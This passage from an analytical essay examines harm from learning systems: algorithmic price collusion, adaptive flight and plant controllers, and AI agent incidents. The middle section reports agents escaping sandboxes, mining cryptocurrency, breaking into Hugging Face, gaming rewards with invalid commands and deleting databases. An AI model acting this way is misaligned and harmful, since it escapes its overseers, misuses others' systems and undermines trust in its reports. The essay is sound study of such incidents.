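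Prices were close to competitive when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a rival's price cut. Giving future profits less weight had a similar effect. Adding competitors lowered profits, but they were still 64% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with three firms and 56% with four. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the code in another programming language and got the same profit gains and price wars.

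### Too slow, too fragile, or just bad at learning

Den Boer and colleagues object that the programs learn far too slowly to matter. A program in the experiment discounts each period's profit by 5% relative to the one before. At that rate, everything it earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total, but learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. During the first 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than competitive profits only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. More patient programs would value the later profits, but in a simplified version with two prices, the share of sessions ending in collusion fell to zero as patience approached its maximum.

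Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale is an open question, but reply that prices start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms could train their programs in simulation. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

The objection about speed is a good reason to doubt that a sensible firm would choose this algorithm. It is less reassuring for buyers, because the firm's discount rate doesn't reduce the prices they pay in period 850,000. But if a period lasts five minutes, that period is about eight years away.

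Another objection is that the high prices come from poor learning. In the two-price version, only 43% of sessions ended in a pair of strategies that den Boer and colleagues would call collusive, yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. They also construct a pair of strategies that produces the same dip and recovery after a price cut but is not an equilibrium, since at least one firm could earn more by changing its strategy. They report that Abada and Lambin blame insufficient exploration. The original experiment provides evidence against this, because profit gains tended to be largest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly, and programs that could not punish priced almost competitively. Collusion and poor learning probably both contribute. Buyers pay the same either way, but if the cause is poor learning, a better algorithm might bring prices down without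 help from regulators.

The results also depend heavily on the algorithm. In the final version of *Artificial Collusion* (*Management Science*, published online June 2026), den Boer and colleagues point out that both firms must use the same program with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative they tried earns more. They think this much coordination would itself suggest a cartel. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 markets had competitive prices. In one of the exceptions, two copies of the UCB algorithm kept prices near the maximum for the whole run.

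Trial and error leads some simulated learners to high prices but not others, and the simulations can't show which kind firms use.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence is from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behavior. They tracked how often each station changed its price, and how fast it responded to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures jumped within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified. Two of the researchers explain the method in a separate article, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

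Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used variation in how widely each station's brand had adopted it. By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, in which case they were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. After adoption, these stations were also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

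This closely resembles the simulated programs' punishments, and it answers the objection that such effects occur only in simulations. But it doesn't show that the programs learned to collude independently. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations bought their software from one developer, a2i Systems, and stations that share a supplier may behave alike for that reason. Clark and Ershov also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can see which algorithm a station uses.

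### Language models as sellers

The complaint about speed largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained when they start the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and prices stayed high partly because the models were avoiding price wars.

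The strongest recent evidence is from Bichler and colleagues, who found that whether prices stay high depends on how the firm sets up the model. Some of their agents received the raw record of recent periods, including the competitor's prices, and set a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even when their products were identical, which is the hardest case for collusion. Other agents received a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set the probability of choosing each price. Two of these drifted toward the competitive price. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other learned to price just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

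*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the less patient agent has more to gain from a quick price cut. Real competitors are likely to differ in patience and in many other ways, so experiments with two identical agents probably overstate the danger of collusion.

### What competition law covers

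Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a firm doesn't break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices rise as a result. Authorities look for communication between competitors, and pricing programs that learn independently don't communicate. Recent enforcement has therefore focused on software that competitors share.

何 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, reports that guests of Atlantic City casino hotels sued, alleging that the hotels gave private data on prices and occupancy to a shared program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. On July 29, 2026, a US federal appeals court found it plausible that this violated the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, but accepted that using an algorithm is not in itself unlawful. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department also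 applies existing Sherman Act principles to pricing software and tells companies to know what data go into it. In the department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, another large landlord has agreed to a proposed settlement.

Some legislators want to go further. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that Maryland has a ban in force and that 24 states are considering more. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, describes European Union guidelines from September 2026 under which shared pricing algorithms can help show that several firms jointly dominate a market.

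These rules still mostly don't cover two programs that share no data and learn separately to set high prices, as in the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain the programs and test them in a simulated market, which no regulator could do with a human sales manager. Clark and Ershov would flag any program that responds to a competitor's price cut in a way that keeps prices high.

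### Would a better model of buyers have lowered prices?

Better knowledge of the market would lower prices in some cases. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Cooper and others on programs that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. Such a program underestimates how many customers a price increase will drive away, so it charges too much by mistake. Buyers also do better when a learner can work out what every price would have earned, which requires knowing how buyers respond and what the competitor charged. In the tests by Bichler and colleagues, markets with two such learners reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while markets where learners knew only the results of their own actions typically took about 600,000. Fisher (2025) describes theoretical models in which better forecasts of demand tempt members of a cartel to undercut it when they expect many customers.

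But a seller with a better model of its buyers can also tell how much each would pay. Suppose a product costs 2 to make, one customer would pay up to 10 and another up to 7. If the seller must charge both the same price, it earns the most at 7, and the first customer keeps a surplus of 3. If it can tell them apart, it charges 10 and 7, and neither keeps any surplus. If the second customer would pay only 5, the best single price is 10, so that customer can buy only if the seller can tell them apart. Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is asking Delta, Uber, Target and several other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, with no agreement between them, each learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

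The German stations provide some indirect evidence. Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, though they should have if the software had raised margins mainly by predicting drivers better. The increase seems to have come from how the stations responded to one another, and a better model of drivers would not necessarily have changed that.

Whether a better model of buyers raises or lowers prices depends mostly on competition. If sellers compete and prices are high because their pricing programs learned badly, a better model would probably lower them. A seller that has no competitors, or that can charge each customer a different price, would more likely use the model to take more from buyers. In both cases the reward is still profit, so the seller will lower a price only when it expects to earn more that way.

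## Software agents that did damage during training

The pricing programs chose among 15 prices, so the worst they could do was overcharge. A language model agent has far more actions to try. It is a model trained on a huge amount of text and connected to tools that let it write a command, have a computer run it and read the result. Engineers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the usual loop. The agent works on a task one command at a time until the episode ends. A scoring program turns the record of the episode into a reward, which for coding tasks usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

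Software agents in training run real commands, so engineers confine them to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain any damage. If the isolation fails, an exploratory command can affect people who have nothing to do with the training.

### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

The Alibaba team was building ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. Each task ran in its own sandbox with limited network access. Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, which were probing the company's internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do long calculations to earn digital money.

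The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They found in the logs that the agent itself had issued the commands that led to the traffic.

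In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. Firewalls mainly block incoming traffic, so a connection that starts on the inside can give an outsider a way past them. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors the team had set aside for other work. No task prompt included instructions to do either, and neither was necessary to complete the tasks.

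The mining took computing power away from training and raised Alibaba's expenses. The researchers also worried about legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation. They did not give a figure for the loss or mention any harm to outsiders.

In response, the researchers reviewed all the logs in their dataset and classified the unsafe behavior they found. They then built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a routine code-editing job that the agent could finish faster by changing protected system files. For later training, they produced solutions to these tasks that avoid the hazards. They also tightened restrictions on the agent, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

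### Why would an agent mine cryptocurrency?

The press reported the story in March 2026, about two months after the paper came out, and added a motive. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, writes that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains the mining as a way to get a higher reward. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects it with safety researchers' old worry that powerful AI systems will seek power whatever their goals are.

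The team's account doesn't establish any of this. The team calls the behaviors "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization", but doesn't explain "instrumental" or report the rewards for the episodes. It is hard to see how mining could have raised those rewards, since mined coins don't help code pass its tests. The outside connection is more likely to have raised them, since it might help an agent reach a file it needs, but the team states that the tasks didn't require one.

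The behavior more likely came from the text that the model learned from. A fan controller that picks settings at random would almost never keep the fans off for eight hours in a row, and randomly chosen commands are much less likely to produce a working mining setup. But a language model tends to produce sequences like the ones it has read, and people have published many instructions for mining and for remote connections. The team's training material also included terminal sessions from developer forums, on subjects such as system administration. An agent that had strayed from its task could have continued with a familiar routine, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. The low probability of finding a harmful sequence at random therefore gives much less protection when the agent is a language model.

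The task may also have prompted the mining. According to a follow-up on X attributed to Alibaba, the model had to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy, and it simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. Mining is a normal subject for such tasks. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate break-ins, includes servers where an attacker has hidden a mining program, in one case disguised as a routine database process. But the follow-up also describes the sandbox as strictly isolated, with no effects outside it, which contradicts the paper and leaves the outside connection unexplained.

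Two other explanations are harder to assess. The tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a file in one of them could have contained instructions to mine even though no prompt did. The team lists malicious files among the ways to attack an agent, but its account of the incident doesn't rule them out here. The behavior could also have spread by luck. If an agent opens a pointless connection and then passes the tests, a reward for the whole episode makes both the useful and the pointless commands more likely. This mostly evens out over many episodes, because the pointless command also turns up in failed attempts, but a rare command may not turn up often enough for that. (The team's training method gives credit to smaller chunks of an episode, which should reduce the problem.)

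ROME may not have been the model responsible. The account appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, which the team did using several language models. But the researchers matched the alerts to reinforcement learning records and blame that kind of training. If another model did the mining while producing examples for ROME, the case was not exploration by a learner.

The best explanation for the mining seems to be a habit learned from text, possibly triggered by a task about mining. If training had reinforced the behavior, it should have become more common over time, but the team saw no clear pattern. This is weak evidence, since the team doesn't report how often the behavior occurred at each stage of training.

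### Missing files at OpenAI

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases of agents escaping from a test environment, inventing results or doing something their users didn't want. Few incidents are publicly documented in enough detail to tell whether the agent was learning at the time. The best exception is a series of events at OpenAI in 2026, which the company described in a long technical report.

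OpenAI reports that on May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which its sandbox couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to get online by attacking an internal service that supplied software packages, but failed. On May 12, an agent in another run needed a protein database it couldn't open, so it left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload the file.

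The next day, an agent in that second experiment, which did have approved web access, searched for the file on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It used a Hugging Face user's access token that was already exposed online. By the end of May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the package service and were using notes there to share what they had learned.

These were trials in the strict sense, because the agents were acting in training runs that could reward their actions. OpenAI also has evidence about reward, which is missing for ROME. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local test website with a particular time, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It received a positive reward. When OpenAI reviewed its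 agents' written reasoning, it found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased during a training run that contributed to one of its research models.

That research model carried out most of a much more serious incident in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find solutions. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that serve its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

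The July break-in and that month's incident at the UK AI Security Institute both happened during testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also discusses the UK incident. In August, before OpenAI published its full report, the software developer Willison (2026) suspected that the key to the OpenAI case was that it happened while a model was in training. He was partly right, because although the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, training had rewarded the same kind of behavior.

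Seen this way, the harm in May came mostly from trying things, while the harm from the July break-in was closer to the kind that comes from keeping what worked. The July break-in was far larger, with agents working together inside another company's systems, whereas in May an agent had used one stranger's token to look for a file.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several changes the company made, including to how it rewards agents. More of its scoring programs now check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They also reward an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they train with tools.

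### A coding assistant that trained on its customers

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains a model called Composer on customers who are using it for real work. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company releases a version, turns customers' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the next version, all in about five hours. Cursor trains on real customers partly because engineers can simulate a computer much more easily than the person using it, and nobody has a model of users good enough to replace them in the trials.

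When Cursor trained Composer, the training software at first threw away any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and the model succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. A real attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid command receives no penalty. The discarded examples don't change the model directly, but each penalty makes real attempts less likely, so invalid commands make up a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

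Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer a question, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It would have made far fewer edits if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

A customer who asks for help and gets a broken command or a needless question loses some time, which is a very small harm. But of these cases, this one is closest to the fan controller, because a learner tries things on people who are trying to work, and its reward leaves out part of the effect on them. The main difference is that much of Composer's reward depends on its customers' reactions. The same trials that taught Composer to avoid work also made it more useful. In a comparison with users, real-time training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and slightly increased the share of edits that stayed in the code.

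### Databases deleted by mistake

Agents can do more damage than this without learning anything. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. A blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup. According to Smith, the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the live database, and the backups were lost too.

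*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July, in which the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

Both agents were doing jobs for users. Developers usually stop adjusting a model before they release it, so a deletion after release earns no reward and doesn't immediately make the model more or less likely to delete another database. (Composer is an exception because it keeps learning from its customers.) A released agent can still explore within a single task, for example by running an unfamiliar command to see what it does. The agent in the July case was mistaken about which database it was using, rather than exploring in this way.

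Access rights that didn't allow deletion would therefore have saved that database, but less exploration would not have. Antipov draws much the same lesson about giving an agent unlimited permissions.

### What the agents knew about people

The cases differ in whether the agent was exploring, and in whether it observed, could predict and was rewarded for its effects on people.

| Case | Exploration? | Who was affected | Observed? | Predictable by the agent? | Counted? |
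|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Possibly | Alibaba | Not clear | Probably | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's training runs in May | Yes | OpenAI and a Hugging Face user | Partly, through the user's token | Probably | Not reliably, and similar conduct earned rewards |
| Composer | Yes | Customers | Yes, through their messages | Probably | In part |
| The deleted databases | No sign of it | The databases' owners | Yes, through instructions and data | Yes, but in July the agent had the wrong database | No reward during use |

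The "probably" entries are based on language models' training text, which includes a great deal about what people own, what they object to and what happens when they lose their work. A thermostat has no such information. If asked directly, a current language model could very likely explain why an employer would object to secret mining on its computers.

The agent may not have used that knowledge when it chose a command. The ROME team's account includes none of the agent's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether it considered Alibaba at all. OpenAI published some of its agents' reasoning from the July test. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, probably without authorization, and continued, "external service unrelated. Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Ignorance can't explain that break-in, because the agent had identified the affected party and the problem before it went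 on.

Other agents in the same incident noticed what was happening and refused to join in, and one called it "clearly unethical". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told KRDO that AI models consider the consequences of their actions only if their developers train them to. That seems a little too strong, because even the agent that went ahead had considered some consequences in its written reasoning. But predicting harm protects people only if it changes what the agent does, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds. In that respect, the agent that went ahead resembles the air-handling controller that has a CO2 reading but is rewarded only for holding a temperature.

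## Learning controllers in aircraft and industrial plants

Controllers in aircraft and factories contain far less information about people than a language model does. They work with pressures, temperatures and valve positions, and their mistakes can kill somebody within seconds. Since the 1950s, engineers have tested controllers that adjust themselves during operation, so there is a long record of how they behave around people.

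### Why a controller has to disturb what it controls

Suppose a controller has to keep a room at a target temperature. Write *y* for the number of degrees by which the room is off target, and *u* for the heat the controller adds (negative for cooling). Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, works through a problem of this form:

y(next) = y + b·u + e

Here *b* is how strongly the room responds to the heater, and *e* is random disturbance with variance σ². The controller doesn't know *b*. It has an estimate b̂, and the variance *P* measures how uncertain that estimate is. After each step, the variance becomes

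P(next) = σ²P / (σ² + u²P).

If *u* is zero, *P* stays the same. A controller that leaves the room alone learns nothing about its heater.

Suppose the room is one degree too warm, b̂ is 1, *P* is 9 and σ² is 1. The formulas then give these results for three possible actions:

| Action | *u* | Expected squared error at the next step | Variance of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
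| Act cautiously | −0.1 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Treat the estimate as exact | −1 | 10.0 | 0.9 |

The cautious action is best if only the next step matters. But a controller that always chooses it can stay stuck for a long time, because it is too uncertain to act firmly and learns very little from weak actions. The bold action gives a bad result at the next step but removes 90% of the variance.

In 1960, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum gave the name dual control to the problem that a controller's actions have to both steer the system and probe it for information. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the two parts as probing and caution, and calls finding the right mix the grand goal of adaptive control. In principle, the best mix follows from an equation that counts the future value of what each action reveals, but the equation is impractical to solve for all but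 the smallest problems. Åström can solve his example numerically only because the controller needs to remember just two numbers.

Like the Bayesian agent, a controller of this kind evaluates a probe only by its own measure, here the squared error in temperature, so harm to an occupant that leaves *y* unchanged doesn't affect which probes it chooses.

### Small steps in a working factory

Factories had a practical way to experiment before Feldbaum published his theory. In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) proposed that a plant should produce both its product and information about how to improve it. The plant's staff vary the settings slightly during normal production and repeat the same few changes until they can distinguish the effects from random variation. The changes are small enough that they shouldn't increase the number of defective goods.

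Small changes take many runs to test. Suppose the yield varies by one percentage point from run to run, and a slightly higher temperature would raise it by half a point. The plant needs about 32 runs at each temperature for that gain to be twice its standard error. If the staff halve the change to be safer and the effect halves too, they need about 128 runs at each temperature.

Box's method is trial and error, but the people who pick the settings work in the plant and can usually predict which changes would endanger those around them.

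Google later tested a version in which a computer picked the changes. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, described the trial in 2018. The system controlled dozens of air-handling units on a server floor, each with a fan and a water valve. It started with a model that predicted no change whatever it did, and for three hours it explored by a bounded random walk. Every 30 seconds, each setting moved by a random amount:

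u(next) = u + v, with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ,

and the software cut off any value outside a safe range taken from historical data. The cap Δ was there because large jumps may wear out the hardware. Without historical data, the researchers would have started with a narrow range and widened it gradually.

This is much gentler than the ε-greedy rule in the imaginary fan controller, which can switch from full speed to off in one random pick. Over the 360 steps in three hours, a random walk typically moves a setting about 11Δ from its starting point, if the range allows it. The servers warm up gradually, so someone watching the sensors has time to step in.

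The researchers then compared three ways of getting a model. Controllers using each one ran the floor for about a day:

| Training data | Running cost (the paper's own units) |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110 |
| A week of records from the existing controllers | 118 |
| 3 hours of always taking the action that looked best | 140 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration did, but the existing controllers had kept the floor so steady that the records contained little information about what the fans and valves do. This is Feldbaum's point, measured on a real building. (The incoming water was somewhat warmer while the third controller ran, and the controllers differed in how closely they held their targets, so the researchers compared only periods when temperatures and pressures were close to target.)

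The best version cost about 9% less to run than the existing controllers. In one comparison, the existing controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers weren't busy. Lazic and colleagues say that measuring the savings precisely would take longer experiments.

The trial is good evidence that a learner can explore a large machine without breaking it, but much weaker evidence about people, because the limits were meant to protect equipment and the model included only variables such as air temperature, pressure and server load. Part of the saving came from running the floor slightly closer to its upper limits for temperature and pressure. The comfort of any technician who has to work there depends on where somebody set those limits.

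### Moving the trials out of the plant

Researchers still use the random walk as a benchmark, for instance in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) explain in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have to negotiate with plant owners over how long a learner may explore, and that the owners often want it to stop experimenting and start saving money. A live plant also yields a reading only every five minutes or every hour. The DeepMind team built a simulator so that learners could safely try a wider range of actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that fast approximate models have since replaced slow airflow simulations, which makes it practical to optimize cooling in real time.

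A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, took this approach further. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes a distillation tower where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the tower level while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The company brought in a learned controller in stages:

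1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it.
2. They checked its behavior against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they couldn't explain an action or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the controller only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.
4. The controller then ran the valves itself, within fixed limits. The plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on, and operators could switch the controller off.

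In its first big test, in January and February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without an operator taking over or any product failing its specification. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has been in routine use for more than four years with no problems that the company blames on the model. Yokogawa, ENEOS's partner in the project, sponsored the article, so the account is probably flattering.

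Even if every figure is right, the four years are evidence only about a finished controller. It had made its early mistakes in the simulator, where nobody could get hurt, and the article doesn't mention any exploration in the real tower. The six months in which the controller only made recommendations gave operators a chance to notice any errors in the simulator before the controller could act on them. During that stage, people who understood the plant made the judgments for which the controller would otherwise have needed a model of humans.

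### How the X-15's controller worked

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. On November 15, 1967, the third of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive (self-adjusting) control system, the Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a NASA review by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), calls the crash the "first and only" aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

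The MH-96 compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast the pilot wanted it to rotate, and moved the tail surfaces to close the gap. The strength of that response is the gain, *k*. With the symbols from the heating example, and leaving out the random disturbance, a controller that sets *u* = −*k·y* produces

y(next) = (1 − b·k)·y.

If *b·k* is 1, the error disappears in one step. If *b·k* is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the aircraft swings farther each time.

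For an aircraft, *b* is how strongly the tail surfaces turn it, which depends on the air. Near the top of an X-15 flight there is almost no air, so *b* is close to zero and the gain has to be very high to be useful. During the descent, *b* rises quickly. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the gain *k* is at its ideal value of 10. If *b* then rises to 0.25 before the gain comes down, each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last, and after ten swings the error has grown nearly 58-fold.

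The X-15's MH-96 flight control system adjusted its gain without measuring the air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised the gain until the control loop reached the edge of instability and just began to oscillate, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This was a very narrow kind of trial and error, with one number to adjust on each of three axes, but it went on throughout the flight with a person on board.

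The system mostly worked well in its 65 flights, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain version for flights outside the atmosphere and the descent afterwards. But the gain was often too high or too low. Looseness in the mechanical linkages delayed the drop in gain during descent. A large, sudden command could also saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillations that the gain changer monitored, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

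The system handled the pilot's commands like any other input. NASA's list of its disadvantages includes "Commands by the pilot and other spurious inputs caused gain reduction". On a 1962 flight, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode was holding it up. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, write that he lost control of the aircraft's roll and heading while the system opposed his stick inputs, and strayed far from his planned course.

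### The last flight of the X-15-3

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of Adams's flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 bomber releases the X-15-3 at 45,000 feet and Adams fires the rocket |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights |
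| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking maneuver, banks too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the automatic damping in pitch and roll |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to the left-hand stick, which fires small control rockets directly |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate, and the control surfaces swing back and forth as fast as they can move |
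| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The ground controllers kept telling Adams he was in good shape. Two seconds after he reported the spin, one of them said, "Let's get your experiment in and the camera on."

The oscillation lasted 17 seconds. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when the system moved them at full speed to control one, they could not move any faster to control the other. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put the final loads at 15 times the force of gravity vertically and 8 times sideways. According to Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the accelerations incapacitated Adams, who died either in the breakup or when the wreckage hit the ground.

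### Did adaptive control kill Michael Adams?

Control engineers often tell the story that way. Åström's history of the field lists the X-15 crash as a disaster of the field's "brave era", when people would "hack a system and fly it!" Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight and concluded that the MH-96 couldn't adapt to the damage done by the electrical fault. They also designed a modern adaptive controller that survived the same simulated fault, and said that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it.

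That simulation is fairly weak evidence about the real crash. Dydek and colleagues worked without recorded flight data, and their model of the electrical fault, an 80% loss of control on one side of the tail, was a guess. Their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, but Adams did recover, and the fatal oscillation came afterward.

NASA's reviews blame a wider set of causes. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the wingtip experiment, which nobody had tested properly for flight, and to the failure of the aircraft's systems and the ground controllers to warn Adams that he might have bad data and control problems. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if the controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. But they also attribute the aircraft's destruction to the oscillation that the MH-96 control system induced, and they list the design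 of its adaptive gain as a contributing factor. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* likewise says that the control system contributed.

A 2017 analysis in the *Journal of Aircraft* found instead that the adaptation was not a causal factor, and attributed the problem to a design error in the structural filters. These filters kept the control system from shaking the tail at the metal's natural vibration frequency. NASA's 1971 report helps explain why a filter could matter so much. Very late in development, engineers found that preventing this shaking required a very strong filter, but the filter also delayed the control signal, which caused other oscillations. They settled on a weaker filter and lowered the whole range of gains.

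The sources agree that the control system oscillated, and the NASA reviewers say that this tore the aircraft apart. The dispute is over whether it oscillated because it adjusted its own gain. If the filters were at fault, a system with the same filters and a fixed high gain could have oscillated too. But Barshi and colleagues say that the MH-96 was known to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and the gain changer had wrongly raised the gain on the two earlier flights that lost roll control. A similar error on the last flight is therefore possible but not established. The 2017 analysis deserves more weight on whether the gain adjustment was to blame, because it addresses that question directly. However, the MH-96 was designed to run at the edge of instability, which left very little margin for error in the filters.

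So the crash is a poor example of harm from trial and error, but a better one of a controller that represents the pilot only as a source of signals. Evidence indicates that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, and Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation probably wouldn't have happened if he had remembered. A controller with a good model of an overloaded pilot might have caught this mistake, as might a switch that turned the system off whenever he took the left-hand stick.

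Later projects kept the adaptation but limited it. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes a rocket controller whose adaptive part can at most halve or double the normal response, and gradually returns it to normal when adaptation isn't needed. Engineers tested the controller on a piloted fighter jet over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

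NASA's Learn-to-Fly project let a controller learn much more, but with no one on board. In a test reported in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), a pilot on the ground took off by remote control and switched on the learning controller at a set altitude. The aircraft made large roll errors at first, then flew more steadily as the controller's model improved, and the pilot landed it.

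### Two cars that were not experimenting

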